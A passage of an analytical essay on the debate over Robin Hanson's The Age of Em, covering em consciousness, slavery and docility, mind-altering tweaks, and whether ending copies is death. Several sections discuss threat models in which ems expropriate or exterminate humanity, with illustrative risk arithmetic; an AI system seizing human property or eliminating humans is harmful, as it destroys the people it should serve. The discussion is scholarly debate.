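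Ronald Bailey's review for Reason was mostly neutral. He doubted that copies would accept being ended as calmly as Hanson expects, though he noted that they would have too little computing time to organize a rebellion. He concluded that how one judges the em world depends on whether one sees ems "as our posterity or as alien replacements". That can't be the whole answer, since people can recognize ems as their descendants and still think, as Alexander does, that too much has been lost. But a reader who sees ems as alien replacements will hardly care how warm, hard-working or content they are.

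## Bryan Caplan: only biological humans count

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and close friend at George Mason, doubts that ems would feel anything at all. Alexander fears that ems would lose much of what makes human life valuable, whereas Caplan thinks they would never have had any of it. He therefore judges the em world almost entirely by what happens to biological humans.

### A book about the wrong people

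In the main one of his two Econlib reviews, Caplan says Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. Hanson warns readers that they may as well stop reading if they see no point in picturing their descendants' lives, and then writes almost entirely about ems. Caplan thinks nearly everyone else would take "descendants" to mean biological humans. In the shorter review, he says an author who was really undecided about em consciousness would have given humans about half the book. He puts their actual share at about 2%.

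Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them equal treatment would have meant a very short book. Caplan replied on Econlib that this was bizarre, because by Hanson's own account humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to their politics, religion and contests for status. Hanson could have tried to answer some of these questions, since he estimates details as specific as how much of a city consists of cooling pipes. But the em era lasts only a year or two, which is too short for religion or family size to change much.

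Hanson has since defended his use of "descendants" at more length in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behavior. He argues that most of these are now cultural, so even ordinary AI inherits them if it picks up human tastes for friendship, music or law. Ems would have a stronger claim, since they would inherit a whole mind. But people often care about biological and cultural inheritance separately. Someone who wants grandchildren isn't usually satisfied when a student adopts their opinions. A machine could also carry on every human custom without feeling anything, as Caplan expects ems to do.

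### Rich shareholders or dead ones

Caplan also thinks Hanson makes a pleasant forecast sound grim by saying that ems would marginalize humans. He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of today's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ran a company. He thinks humans in the em economy would be in a similar position, and he compares worrying about them to pitying General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars themselves. Hanson replied that he had borrowed the language of people who complained at his talks about humans no longer being at the center of the action.

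In a post on slavery, Caplan (2016) predicted that most ems would effectively be slaves, but called this "a great outcome" if they aren't conscious. In that case, humans would be rich and safe, and ems would feel no pain. He granted that if ems are conscious, their lives would be hard or even hellish.

The comparison with General Motors is reassuring only to people who own shares. Caplan also expects far slower growth than Hanson, so on his own forecast humans would take much longer to become rich.

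Caplan reverses his verdict if humans die out. After Hanson scored the em future at 5 and the same future without biological humans at 4.9, Caplan wrote on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened. Even an infinite population of ems, he said, "would not mitigate this unparalleled disaster". He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't understand why Hanson didn't try to reconcile that horror with his calm about the distant future.

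Hanson's calm may come partly from how he thinks about copies. In *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*, a 2009 essay, Caplan recalls asking Hanson whether he would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then blew off his biological head with a shotgun. Hanson answered, "I'd say that I just got smaller." But Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred people, so this view would be little comfort to nearly everyone else, for whom extinction would still mean death.

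### The risk per em generation

Hanson hopes that ems would treat humans as workers now treat retirees. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on, and partly because many workers have close ties to retired people. Ems would have similar reasons to leave human property alone if they shared institutions with humans and kept social ties to them. Hanson admits that, unlike workers, who expect to retire, ems don't expect to become human. But retired ems would be vulnerable much as humans would be, so ems would have some reason to avoid setting a precedent by mistreating humans.

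Caplan replied that these protections would have to last a very long time by the ems' clocks. Suppose each em generation has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. If a hundred generations pass in a calendar year, and the risk is the same and independent each time, the chance that humans keep their property all year is

0.995^100 ≈ 0.61.

The chance of expropriation is therefore about 39%, which Caplan gives as around 40%.

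The result depends heavily on the number of generations. At a thousand times human speed, ems experience a thousand years in one calendar year, so a hundred generations in that calendar year would last only ten subjective years each.

| Length of an em generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation within the year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% |
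| 100 subjective years (a full career) | 10 | 5% |

Caplan, like Hanson, speaks of millennia of em experience, which would raise these figures. Three thousand years would contain 120 generations of 25 years, each with a chance of expropriation, for a total risk of about 45%.

The risks may not be independent, either. Suppose there is a 5% chance that ems turn out hostile, in which case each generation has a 10% chance of expropriating humans, and a 95% chance that humans are completely safe. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the total over a hundred generations is only about 5%. Caplan expects the risk to grow. He thinks that within a few generations ems would have a separate identity and few ties to humans, who would own most of the wealth while doing none of the work. He considers genocide plausible in those conditions.

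The 40% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has evidence for any particular risk per generation. It still shows a weakness in the comparison with retirees. Pension systems today have to survive one year of politics per calendar year, while human property would have to survive about a thousand years of politics in the same time.

Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry. Caplan answered that he wasn't asking for guarantees. He said his argument implied that humans would likely be wiped out a year into the em era (though 40% is less than even odds) and asked Hanson what was wrong with it.

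Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks employers would copy people too docile to rebel. He even ended his review by hoping that the age of em comes, though he considers it "astronomically unlikely". His arithmetic shows the danger if ems are as human as Hanson says.

### The Soho Forum debate

On October 17, 2016, Hanson and Caplan debated at the Soho Forum in New York. Hanson defended the resolution that "robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages", and Caplan opposed it.

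Much of the disagreement was about the word "dominate". Hanson used it to mean roughly being the most important part of something. In that sense, he said, tractors already dominate farming, and Mark Zuckerberg does not dominate Facebook. Caplan complained afterwards on Econlib (2016) that this was a very weak sense, and that the ems in Hanson's book would dominate humans by any dictionary definition. That claim fits poorly with his June review, where he said robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders.

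Caplan now pointed to extermination as the clearest form of domination. He reported that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson corrected this in a comment, saying he had meant to say at most 30%, not at least, though he wasn't sure what he had actually said.

Hanson's 30% is a ceiling, so the risk could be much smaller, but the ceiling isn't far from Caplan's figure. With a hundred independent generations in a year, a 30% yearly risk is about 0.36% per generation, compared with Caplan's 0.5%. Hanson's number is for extermination and Caplan's was for expropriation, but humans who had lost their property and couldn't earn wages would depend on the ems' charity to survive.

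The debate didn't shift the balance of opinion in the room. According to the columnist Lenore Skenazy, in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (2016), as many people switched from Caplan's side to Hanson's as the reverse.

### Whether the material matters

In a comment on Econlib, Hanson had already answered Caplan's horror at the 4.9. He said that horror made sense only to people who believe a creature must contain many atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen atoms) to be conscious or have moral value. He called this a "bizarrely numerological moral theory".

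Caplan could answer that he cares about feelings, not oxygen. He thinks living brains produce feelings and has seen no good reason to believe that computers running models of brains would too. Hanson's joke is a stronger objection to someone who thinks ems would count for nothing even if they felt as much as humans do. Caplan doesn't need that view, because if ems feel nothing, adding more of them can't make up for anyone's death.

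The same condition applies to a charge Hanson later made about AI in general. As *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs it, he thinks people who fear future AIs more than future humans arbitrarily favor their own group. That follows only if AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people or to create a future with almost no value. Likewise, choosing humans over ems isn't favoritism if ems can't be harmed.

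Caplan made his fullest case for doubting em consciousness in a post for Econlib (2016). We directly observe only our own feelings, so we have to infer other people's, and behavior can mislead us. A diary contains claims to have thoughts, and *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than most people do, but neither is conscious. Almost everyone thinks a mouse is conscious, though it expresses far less, and a monk remains conscious after taking a vow of silence. Caplan concludes that people who would believe a machine has feelings because it acts as if it does are ignoring how full the world already is of "duck calls", things that imitate the signs of feeling without having any.

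This is a good reason not to rely on behavior alone, but an em is more like a person than a novel is. *War and Peace* describes feelings convincingly because Tolstoy had feelings, and nothing in the book resembles what went on in his brain when he wrote it. An em of Tolstoy would model that process cell by cell. Caplan has to explain why reproducing the process wouldn't be enough to produce feelings.

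Caplan and Hanson had argued about this years before. Hanson wrote in *Philosophy Kills*, a 2009 blog post, that people are made of the signals their brain cells send each other. He reasoned that because our bodies constantly swap atoms with the world without our noticing, a mind would feel just the same if new parts exchanged the same signals. Caplan replied on Econlib that studying a brain can't show that a program simulating it would be conscious. He wrote that drawing this conclusion makes about as much sense as concluding that the program could be poured over a fire to put it out because a real brain could.

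But some simulations do reproduce the real thing. A simulated calculator really does arithmetic, even though simulated water isn't wet, and the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like arithmetic or wetness. Hanson's argument also has a gap. An em without feelings wouldn't notice that anything was missing, so a mind that didn't notice its new parts might still have stopped feeling.

Commenters pressed Caplan with a harder case, in which surgeons replace his neurons one at a time with artificial ones that send the same signals. He would go on saying that he felt fine, so when would his feelings stop? Another commenter replied that the same reasoning would work for lumps of plastic, since no single lump would make a noticeable difference, yet enough of them would kill him. But unlike plastic, working replacements would never change what he said and did. Caplan therefore has to accept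 that someone's feelings could disappear while they went on describing them in detail, which is very hard to believe but not contradictory.

### What each side needs to be true

Hanson is right about em consciousness if the pattern of signals in a brain is enough for feeling, whatever carries the signals, but Caplan is right if feeling depends on something in living brains that a model of their signals would leave out.

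| | Ems feel nothing | Ems feel as humans do |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay rich and safe | A great outcome, as Caplan says | Good or terrible, depending on how ems' lives go |
| Humans die out | A disaster with nothing to offset it | A huge loss that the ems' lives might or might not outweigh |

Caplan's side has serious defenders. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block, John Searle and Anil Seth among those who think consciousness needs a biological basis. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* notes that Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems, not to computation. Schwitzgebel finds neither of the two main versions of the view entirely compelling. He says it isn't always clear which property computers are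 supposed to lack, or why it matters.

Caplan's own theory of mind supports him less than one might expect. In *Solving the Mind-Body Problem*, a paper he wrote for Searle's class in 1992, he argued that the brain causes the mind but that the mind is a separate, nonphysical thing. He wrote that this might just be a brute fact, as gravity appears to be, but a brute fact could connect minds to patterns of signals as easily as to living cells. His best evidence was introspection, which can tell him only that he has a mind, not whether an emulation would have one.

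Caplan also held that the mind affects the brain. If so, a model that left out the mind should behave differently from the original person. An em that behaved just like the original would then be evidence that the emulation had also produced a mind, or that Caplan was wrong about the mind's influence.

Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that people in a survey would see expressive robot characters, such as those in the television series *Westworld*, as creatures we should avoid hurting. Caplan declined in a post for Econlib (2017) because he thought people might say this without acting on it, just as most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. He offered to bet instead that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job. Both bets are about how people would treat ems, not whether ems feel anything. Viewers can pity the fictional robots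 in *Westworld*, which gives some support to Caplan's warning about appearances.

Doubt about em consciousness matters even to people who think Hanson is probably right. The forum post *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* raises the possibility that the truth is some third option nobody has thought of. It argues that uploading is still worth the risk for someone who would otherwise die, but that the doubt makes Hanson's em scenario less appealing. That seems right, because a dying person has much less to lose than humanity does.

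The same doubt is a reason not to treat ems like paper. If there is a 10% chance that a trillion enslaved ems can suffer, the expected number of victims is 100 billion, roughly the number of people born since farming began.

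## Would competition keep em minds human?

Even if the first ems feel everything humans feel, they might not stay that way. An employer who could get more work out of a mind by making it less human would have a reason to do so, and competitors would have to follow. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls this the core issue between him and his critics. They expect competition to "devolve into hell" unless strong moral feelings or some other lucky circumstance holds it back. He was used to hearing this from people outside economics but was surprised to hear it from Caplan, a libertarian economist.

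Caplan expects owners to copy the most obedient people they can find. Alexander worries more about what employers would do to ordinary minds after copying them. Nick Bostrom, in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, imagines minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to outside programs until nobody is left who feels anything.

### Owning the most docile people

In July 2016, Caplan predicted on Econlib that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't stop people from owning them. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what situation each copy wakes up in, and they would choose docile people, much as farmers breed docile animals.

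Caplan bases this prediction on his view that sympathy for strangers does a great deal to restrain people. Hanson tried to summarize that view in *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, and Caplan graded the summary on Econlib. He agreed that without sympathy, courts would favor different people, and that a modern worker would earn an owner far more as a slave than as a free worker. He denied that most of the world would then be enslaved, since that would take several major wars ending in total defeat. But he expects people to treat ems worse than other mammals, and more like video game characters.

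He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn that someone is a machine. A commenter countered with a short story about a person who feels terrible guilt for hurting a household robot that shrieks and bleeds. Fiction can't settle the matter. But the first ems would have an advantage over the robots in these stories, because they would remember families and friends who might still recognize them.

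Caplan also thinks copying would remove an owner's main selfish reason for restraint, which is not knowing how much a slave can do. His example on Econlib is an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output, and then has to kill nine out of ten. An em's owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives and see what they achieve. If the test copies of a lawyer managed twelve contracts a day, the owner could demand twelve from every other copy and would seldom have to punish one for missing an impossible target.

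Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. Caplan answered that the research behind this claim covers workers who can quit. He pointed to the Soviet nuclear program, whose top scientists feared execution, couldn't leave, and quickly built Stalin a bomb. He thought Soviet and Nazi labor camps produced little because they existed mainly to crush enemies.

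The Soviet case shows that frightened people can do difficult work for years, which is more than Hanson's evidence would suggest, but it doesn't show that fear made them better at it. American scientists had built the first bomb in about three years without being threatened with execution, and Soviet spies had passed on much of its design.

In a comment on Econlib, Peter McCluskey raised a practical difficulty with human control of ems. A human owner who checked on typical ems once a day would see them about once every three of their years, and the fastest managers might work for millennia between checks. McCluskey thought a firm under that much human control would be too static to compete. Owners could put ems in charge of other ems, but he expected em managers to feel for their workers as human managers do. Caplan's view offers an answer. He thinks slave owners chose overseers for their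 lack of sympathy, and an owner of ems would need to find only one such person to copy.

### Whether docility pays

Caplan says docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything to frighten them. He notes that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them compliant. Hanson replies that docility could matter more than every other trait only if ems rebelled often and at great cost. If they did, free workers would be cheaper. If owners prevented rebellion by choosing extremely docile people, they would lose creativity and initiative, and free workers would again be better.

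But some people may be both brilliant and docile, and an owner would only need to find a few. Suppose one person in a hundred is docile enough, and docility is unrelated to ability. On a bell curve, the thousand ablest of seven billion people are at least about five standard deviations above average, and the thousand ablest docile people are at least about four. An owner who insisted on docility would therefore give up roughly one standard deviation of ability, which is a lot in a market where an em 5% slower than its rivals can't pay for its hardware.

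Obedience would also save the owner very little in wages. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, Hanson dismissed the idea of selecting people willing to give everything to their employer, writing that "with near subsistence wages there's not much to donate." A reader on Overcoming Bias added that a docile em isn't cheaper to hire, because every em has to accept the market wage or not exist.

In a comment on *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's survey on Overcoming Bias, another reader argued that small costs could wipe out the profit from owning ems. If ems earn 0.1% more than they cost to run, an owner who spends 0.1% of those running costs on monitoring makes nothing. The reader suggested that an owner could make the cost per copy tiny by raising one em under constant punishment, copying it many times, and only pretending that the punishments will continue. But if the copies worked even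 0.1% less well than free ems, the profit would still disappear.

Low wages make slavery unattractive only if owned ems are no more productive than free ones. If fear raised output by 5%, owners would gain fifty times the surplus in the reader's example. Owners might also take the roughly two free hours a day that Hanson thinks competition could leave a typical em.

### The audit of five random pages

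In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Caplan concludes that if employers choose robot-like people, ems will differ little in practice from other AI, and it is silly to discuss ems' love lives or religion. Hanson thought docility mattered little to most of the book, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

Caplan used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology. He published his verdicts on Econlib and estimated that he had judged 80% of the claims wrong. Hanson recounted the verdicts on Overcoming Bias and found that Caplan had judged 12 of 19 claims wrong, or 63%.

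Half of the 12 disputes came from Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like. For instance, Hanson had suggested that since ems never get physically sick, they might claim temporary mental illness to get out of social obligations. Caplan replied that robot-like ems wouldn't make excuses. He also doubted that they would form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams and not their own.

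Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about security, cities and wealth. Hanson thought well-designed computers could protect ems from theft, assault and disease, and Caplan asked why computer viruses wouldn't trouble them as germs trouble humans. Caplan doubted that beings in virtual reality would need to crowd into large cities, and Hanson answered that fast ems notice delays even across a single city. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to shrink, while in Caplan's scenario humans keep all of it because "Humans own ems, ems own nothing."

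Hanson's figure of 31% wrong without the disputes over docility assumes that Caplan would accept all six of those claims if he changed his mind about docility. Caplan never said he would. He might even withdraw one of his agreements, because he accepted Hanson's hope that humans could live like retirees only because he expects robot-like ems to leave them alone. If he disputed that claim instead, the figure would be 7 out of 19, or 37%. Three of his seven agreements were also just "Very vague, but ok."

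These percentages record the opinions of one economist, Caplan, who cited no research for them, so they don't measure the book's accuracy. But the audit suggests that Hanson underestimated how much depends on docility, which was the reason for half of a hostile reader's objections on randomly chosen pages.

### What the history of slavery shows

Hanson read the economics of slavery because Caplan had told him to, and reported on it in *The Future of Slavery*. He treats slavery as a bundle of rights over someone's pain, actions and income, which owners have divided up in different ways.

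| Arrangement | How it works | Hanson's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner directs the slave's actions and often threatens or inflicts pain | Rowing galleys, mining silver, picking cotton |
| Mixed control | The slave has some discretion and keeps some income or status; pain is rare | Domestic service and complex jobs |
| Debt | The slave owes a fixed payment or a share of income but is otherwise mostly free | Many slaves in southern US cities |
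| Ransom | The owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates | Purchases of freedom, often on credit |

Hanson found that slave owners mostly used milder arrangements for work that needed attention, judgment or a pleasant manner, because harsh treatment made slaves worse at such work. He expects em jobs to be complex, so he thinks full control would be efficient in only a few. In the rest, an employer could do about as well by lending an em money and collecting the repayments.

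He found no data on how much owners paid for docility. Slave prices in the US South were higher for men, people with artisan skills, and slaves whose seller guaranteed that they weren't sick and wouldn't run away. Personality researchers class docility as part of passivity, which goes mainly with neuroticism and, less strongly, with agreeableness and low openness to experience. Of these traits, only agreeableness suggests better work in most jobs today. But the guarantee against running away gives Caplan some support, because buyers were paying for a kind of compliance.

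On Econlib, Caplan explains the milder treatment differently. He says domestic slaves had easier lives because owners feel more sympathy for people they see every day, and artisans did because owners couldn't tell how productive the artisans were. Copying would let an em's owner test how productive the em is. This would work less well for work that changes from month to month, since a test on one project reveals little about the next.

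In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the historian Bradley Hansen (2016) said he had no idea what an em was, but he corrected several of the survey's facts about slavery. Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10% of the US South's population. By Hansen's figures, they made up at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also said that white men fathered only 1% or 2% of slave babies, and that the sexual side of slavery was overrated. Hansen replied that nobody knows the true figure, but that as many as 10% of former slaves questioned by African American interviewers said their father was white. And because most slaves lived on plantations with at least 15 enslaved people, even 1% or 2% could mean that a large proportion of owners had fathered a slave.

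Hansen also objected to Hanson treating indentured servitude as temporary slavery and suggesting that southern owners might have let slaves buy their freedom on credit if credit markets had worked better. Historians have found that those markets were well developed and helped people buy slaves.

Two of these corrections weaken Hanson's case about ems. He argued that ancient societies never came close to enslaving nearly everyone, but slaves were a majority in South Carolina, where the government enforced property rights. He also lists better credit as a trend that discourages slavery, but in the South it helped slavery expand. His finding about complex jobs holds, but slaves who were trusted and had some money were still not free. The history therefore supports his claim that ems would have human personalities more strongly than his claim that most of them would be free.

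Hanson's best reason to expect free ems is how the era would begin. He expects the first ems to be well-paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. Because the first scans destroy the brain, people would agree to be scanned only if they expected decent treatment, though someone could scan them against their will. Ems who later fell on hard times could run more slowly instead of selling themselves into slavery. But Hanson admits that attitudes may change, and that if the law ever allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill every job for which slavery was efficient.

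### Stimulants and control of reward

Employers could also make ems less human by tweaking their minds, without owning them or choosing docile people. In his *Book review*, Alexander considers tweaks that work like drugs. Doctors hesitate to prescribe stimulants because of addiction and harm to the body, but ems have no bodies, and an employer could restore an addicted em from a backup. A simulated stimulant could act on only one part of the brain. Research would be quick because scientists could run a randomized trial on thousands of copies of one person and reload any that died.

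Alexander thinks employers would then have no reason not to drug everyone all the time. He mentions a song about a contract-drafting em whose mind wanders to philosophy. He says nobody would need to delete that em, since its employer could just raise the dose.

Alexander is more worried about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. Ems who controlled their own reward could feel as good as they liked and might stop caring about leisure. If their bosses controlled it, the ems might never want to think about anything except the task in front of them. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, because a slave can at least wish to be somewhere else.

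He also uses Hanson's own reasoning about selection to argue against him. Even if 99% of people would refuse such a tweak in horror, the em economy can fill its jobs with copies of the 1% who would accept it.

Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that evolution kept most parts of the human mind because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and reusing them usually makes more sense than discarding them. He therefore expects breaks, daydreams and office politics, all of which he considers useful, to survive among ems. He adds that breaks seem to help workers no matter how motivated they are.

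By Hanson's own figures, an em's performance drops by about 6% over an hour of work, and it then needs six minutes to recover. It averages 97% of its best during that hour, so in 66 minutes it does as much as a fully rested em would do in about 58. A tweak that abolished fatigue would therefore raise its output by about 13%, a gain few employers could ignore. But an hour-long spur takes no break, so the same tweak would raise its output by only about 3%. For short tasks, employers can get most of the benefit by using a fresh copy, without altering its mind.

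Hanson's other points apply much less to spurs. A spur with one hour to live and a well-defined task doesn't need to notice new opportunities or stay on good terms with colleagues, because its long-lived original can do both. Competition might therefore leave the planners and managers fairly human while employers give their spurs stimulants. An hour of intense concentration, with the original's consent, is fairly similar to what some students do before an exam. Spurs whose employers controlled their feelings would be much worse off, and most ems at any one time would be spurs.

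Small savings could also justify a lot of research. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that an em doing the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry, and that even a modest license fee would make its designers rich. Another reader, commenting on Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, imagined a help-line em that can't take offense no matter how much callers swear at it, and a programmer with no desire for sex or glory.

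Removing such things cleanly may be hard. When one commenter supposed that engineers could delete self-awareness and keep the intellect, Hanson replied on Econlib that nobody knows of a part of the brain they could cut out to do that. The commenter answered that people who could emulate a whole brain would surely understand its parts far better than we do. That doesn't follow, since an emulation only has to copy the parts and their connections. But with a working copy to experiment on, researchers would come to understand the brain much faster.

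### Minds that outsource their thinking

In Bostrom's scenario, a mind gains an advantage each time it hires a program that does part of its thinking better or more cheaply. *Technology will destroy human nature* quotes the passage in which he asks why anyone should know arithmetic when "Arithmetic-Modules Inc." can do the accounts, or be good with language when a professional language module is for hire. The process requires no cruelty, and nobody has to alter a brain. *Superintelligence 18* summarizes the chapter's conclusion: if the programs aren't conscious and the process goes far enough, Earth might have an advanced civilization with nobody there to benefit.

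Bostrom is also unsure whether ems who remained conscious would enjoy working all the time. Employers would probably choose people who like work, and ems would avoid many things that make people unhappy today, such as injury. But happiness evolved under other conditions, and it might not make an em work harder.

Outsourcing mental tasks would probably not make ems lose consciousness as gradually as the scenario suggests. An em that uses a program for arithmetic still runs the part of its brain that once did arithmetic, and still pays for the hardware. Like a person with a calculator, it saves time without becoming less conscious. To save hardware, engineers would have to switch off that part without damaging the rest, which Hanson assumes they mostly can't do. As long as he is right, the em either stays whole because some of the job still needs it, or loses the job altogether. Other software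 could still replace all ems and leave no conscious workers, but this would happen without ems gradually losing consciousness.

In his 2017 post *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson argued that people are too quick to assume such a replacement. Human minds now run on brains, which improve far more slowly than computers. Once both kinds of software ran on the same hardware, the outcome would depend on which was better for each task, and human-like minds would have an advantage because they fit existing languages, firms and laws. When he polled his Twitter followers, only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds people write today. Most of those who expected it to lose were thinking of kinds nobody has invented yet.

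Hanson concluded that human-like software is at least as likely as any known rival to have successful descendants, but that those descendants will probably change a great deal. This is little comfort to anyone who wants minds to stay human, because a line of ems could outcompete its rivals and still keep almost nothing its founder would recognize.

One commenter on Econlib (2016) hoped for something close to what Bostrom fears. He wanted to copy the best minds, use fast artificial evolution to find which parts make them intelligent and which make them human, and remove the human parts. He argued that the result wouldn't be cruel because nothing left could suffer. That would be better than a trillion miserable slaves, but worse than a trillion people with good lives, if ems could have those instead.

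### Early ems and later ones

Hanson limits his claim more than some of his critics notice. He offers no long-term assurances, and says only that he doesn't expect thoughtless workers to be the most productive in the *early* em era. He is probably right about that period. Engineers would have few ways to tweak minds and little experience with them, the first ems would be capable volunteers, and work that needs judgment has usually gone to people with some freedom to use it.

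His evidence becomes much weaker after that. Studies of breaks, personality and motivation cover at most a few decades and describe people with unaltered brains, nearly all of them free to leave their jobs. Slaves weren't free to leave, but no owner could copy them or adjust their minds. The em era would last a thousand subjective years or more, and its researchers would work at the same speed as everyone else.

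Small changes could add up in that time. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that researchers find one new tweak every ten subjective years, and that each one cuts the cost of a job by 1%. After a thousand subjective years the cost would be

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

of what it was at the start, and a clan that had refused every tweak would charge nearly three times as much as its rivals. No single step need take away much that anyone would miss. Hanson expects the gains from tweaks to run out early, in which case the total would be far smaller, but this is one of his least tested assumptions. The tweaks might also make ems more human in some respects, for example by improving memory or easing depression.

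To find out who is right, someone would have to run altered and unaltered copies of the same worker for several subjective years on a job that needs judgment, and compare how much each produces per dollar of hardware. A similar trial could compare frightened copies with free ones. Employers would have strong reasons to run these trials. At a thousand times human speed, a five-year trial would take less than two days, so the answer might come too late for ordinary humans to do much about it.

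Emulated animals could provide a weaker test sooner. If researchers could remove the circuits for mating from an emulated mouse and it still explored and learned as well as before, that would cast doubt on Hanson's view that the parts of a mind are hard to separate. If every such cut made the mouse worse at unrelated tasks, Alexander and Bostrom would have less to fear. Neither kind of test could show whether an altered em still felt anything, because an em that had stopped feeling might work just as well and still say it was happy.

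## Are poor, hard-working and soon-ended lives worth living?

Even if ems feel what humans feel and competition leaves their minds recognizably human, a typical em earns barely enough to exist, works for most of its waking hours and may last only an afternoon. Whether such a life is better for the em than never existing depends partly on what a copy loses when it stops, and partly on whether pleasant memories can make up for spending almost all of its life at work. Someone who thinks each of these lives is slightly good may still doubt that a trillion of them would make the world better.

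### A forgotten party or a death

The title of Hanson's essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?* suggests comparing the end of a spur to forgetting a party. Someone who drinks so much that they remember nothing the next day has lost an evening, but we don't think of them as having died. In the *Book review*, Alexander similarly says that for an em with a thousand other copies around, going to sleep for good would feel like handing things back to another version of itself.

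The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a close parallel in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a machine scans his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Earlier models destroyed the original, so using one felt like travel. A new model leaves him standing but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live and his replica has forty years. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. Parfit rejects the view that this prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, though he says it is natural to think so. Parfit (1987) again called it "about as good as ordinary survival". He thinks what matters is that someone carries on his memories, character and plans, even if that person isn't strictly him.

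Parfit bases part of his case on a real sleeping pill. Someone who takes it may stay awake for an hour and later remember nothing of the second half. During that half hour, they are in much the same position as the dying man on Earth, because nobody will remember their thoughts. If they solve a problem, they have to write themselves a letter about it, much as a spur has to file a report. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

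Unlike the man on Earth and his replica, the person who takes the pill and the person who wakes up don't exist at the same time. The philosopher Jeff Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, a set of lecture notes on Parfit, finds it hard to believe that this difference matters much. He compares the pill case to another of Parfit's, in which a student splits his mind for ten minutes to try two solutions to an exam problem and then reunites it. But a spur's line of thought stops without rejoining the original's.

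That difference seems more important than the similarity. Someone who takes the pill falls asleep and wakes up with the same living brain. A person who thinks survival requires a continuing brain, or an unbroken stream of experience, can therefore see taking the pill as forgetting and the end of a spur as death.

Parfit's argument is stronger against people who think survival requires a single successor. Speaks illustrates it with a patient whom surgeons can save only by moving half of the brain into a new body. Each half has a 60% chance of surviving the operation. If the surgeons try both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But both may work, and then neither resulting person has a better claim to be the patient. If survival requires exactly one successor, trying both halves gives only a 48% chance of survival (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the patient should ask the surgeons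 to try just one, though hardly anyone would.

A rule that no one survives having two successors would be even stranger for ems. An em would cease to exist whenever it made a spur, so a busy planner would die several times a day without noticing. But the surgery is compatible with the view that survival requires a living brain to continue, since half of the brain survives in each new body.

### After an hour and after a year

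In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky presents the dispute as a video call. Someone wakes in a hotel room and learns that they are a temporary copy with half a work report to write. The original explains that tomorrow someone will wake up with the same mind, friends and memories, apart from one missing day, and asks how this differs from an ordinary night's sleep. "I still think this might be dying," the copy says. The original eventually lets the copy choose between retiring to a slower community and staying at full speed as something like an identical twin. If the copy stays, neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again.

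Another of Karnofsky's characters fears death because nobody like her would be left in the world, her plans would be cut short, and people who care about her would lose her. Almost none of this happens when an hour-old spur ends. A near-perfect match survives, the spur's only separate plan was its task, and nobody has had time to become attached to it rather than to the original. Its hour of thoughts and feelings is lost, but judged by her reasons for fearing death, its ending is much closer to forgetting a party than to dying.

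A copy that has lived apart from its original for a year is different, because it may have married, learned a trade, or fallen out with a friend and meant to apologize. A defender of the forgetting view could reply that someone who loses a year's memories to amnesia hasn't died, however sad the loss. But people with amnesia can go home to the same spouse and job and relearn what they forgot. The copy's original has a different life, perhaps with a different spouse, and can't simply take over the copy's, so the copy's ending is much closer to a death.

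There is no obvious point between an hour and a year at which the change happens. *Superintelligence 18*, in its summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes turning off a copy as "in a sense killing a person". In the discussion, the participant who proposed treating each family of copies as one citizen accepted that a family might sometimes have to end a member. Another objected that being a copy is a matter of degree, and asked when a member would gain the right to leave and not be killed. The first participant suggested moving a copy's memories into a similar copy instead of deleting it, but didn't know whether this was feasible. Moving memories would be especially hard if engineers understand emulated brains as poorly as Hanson assumes.

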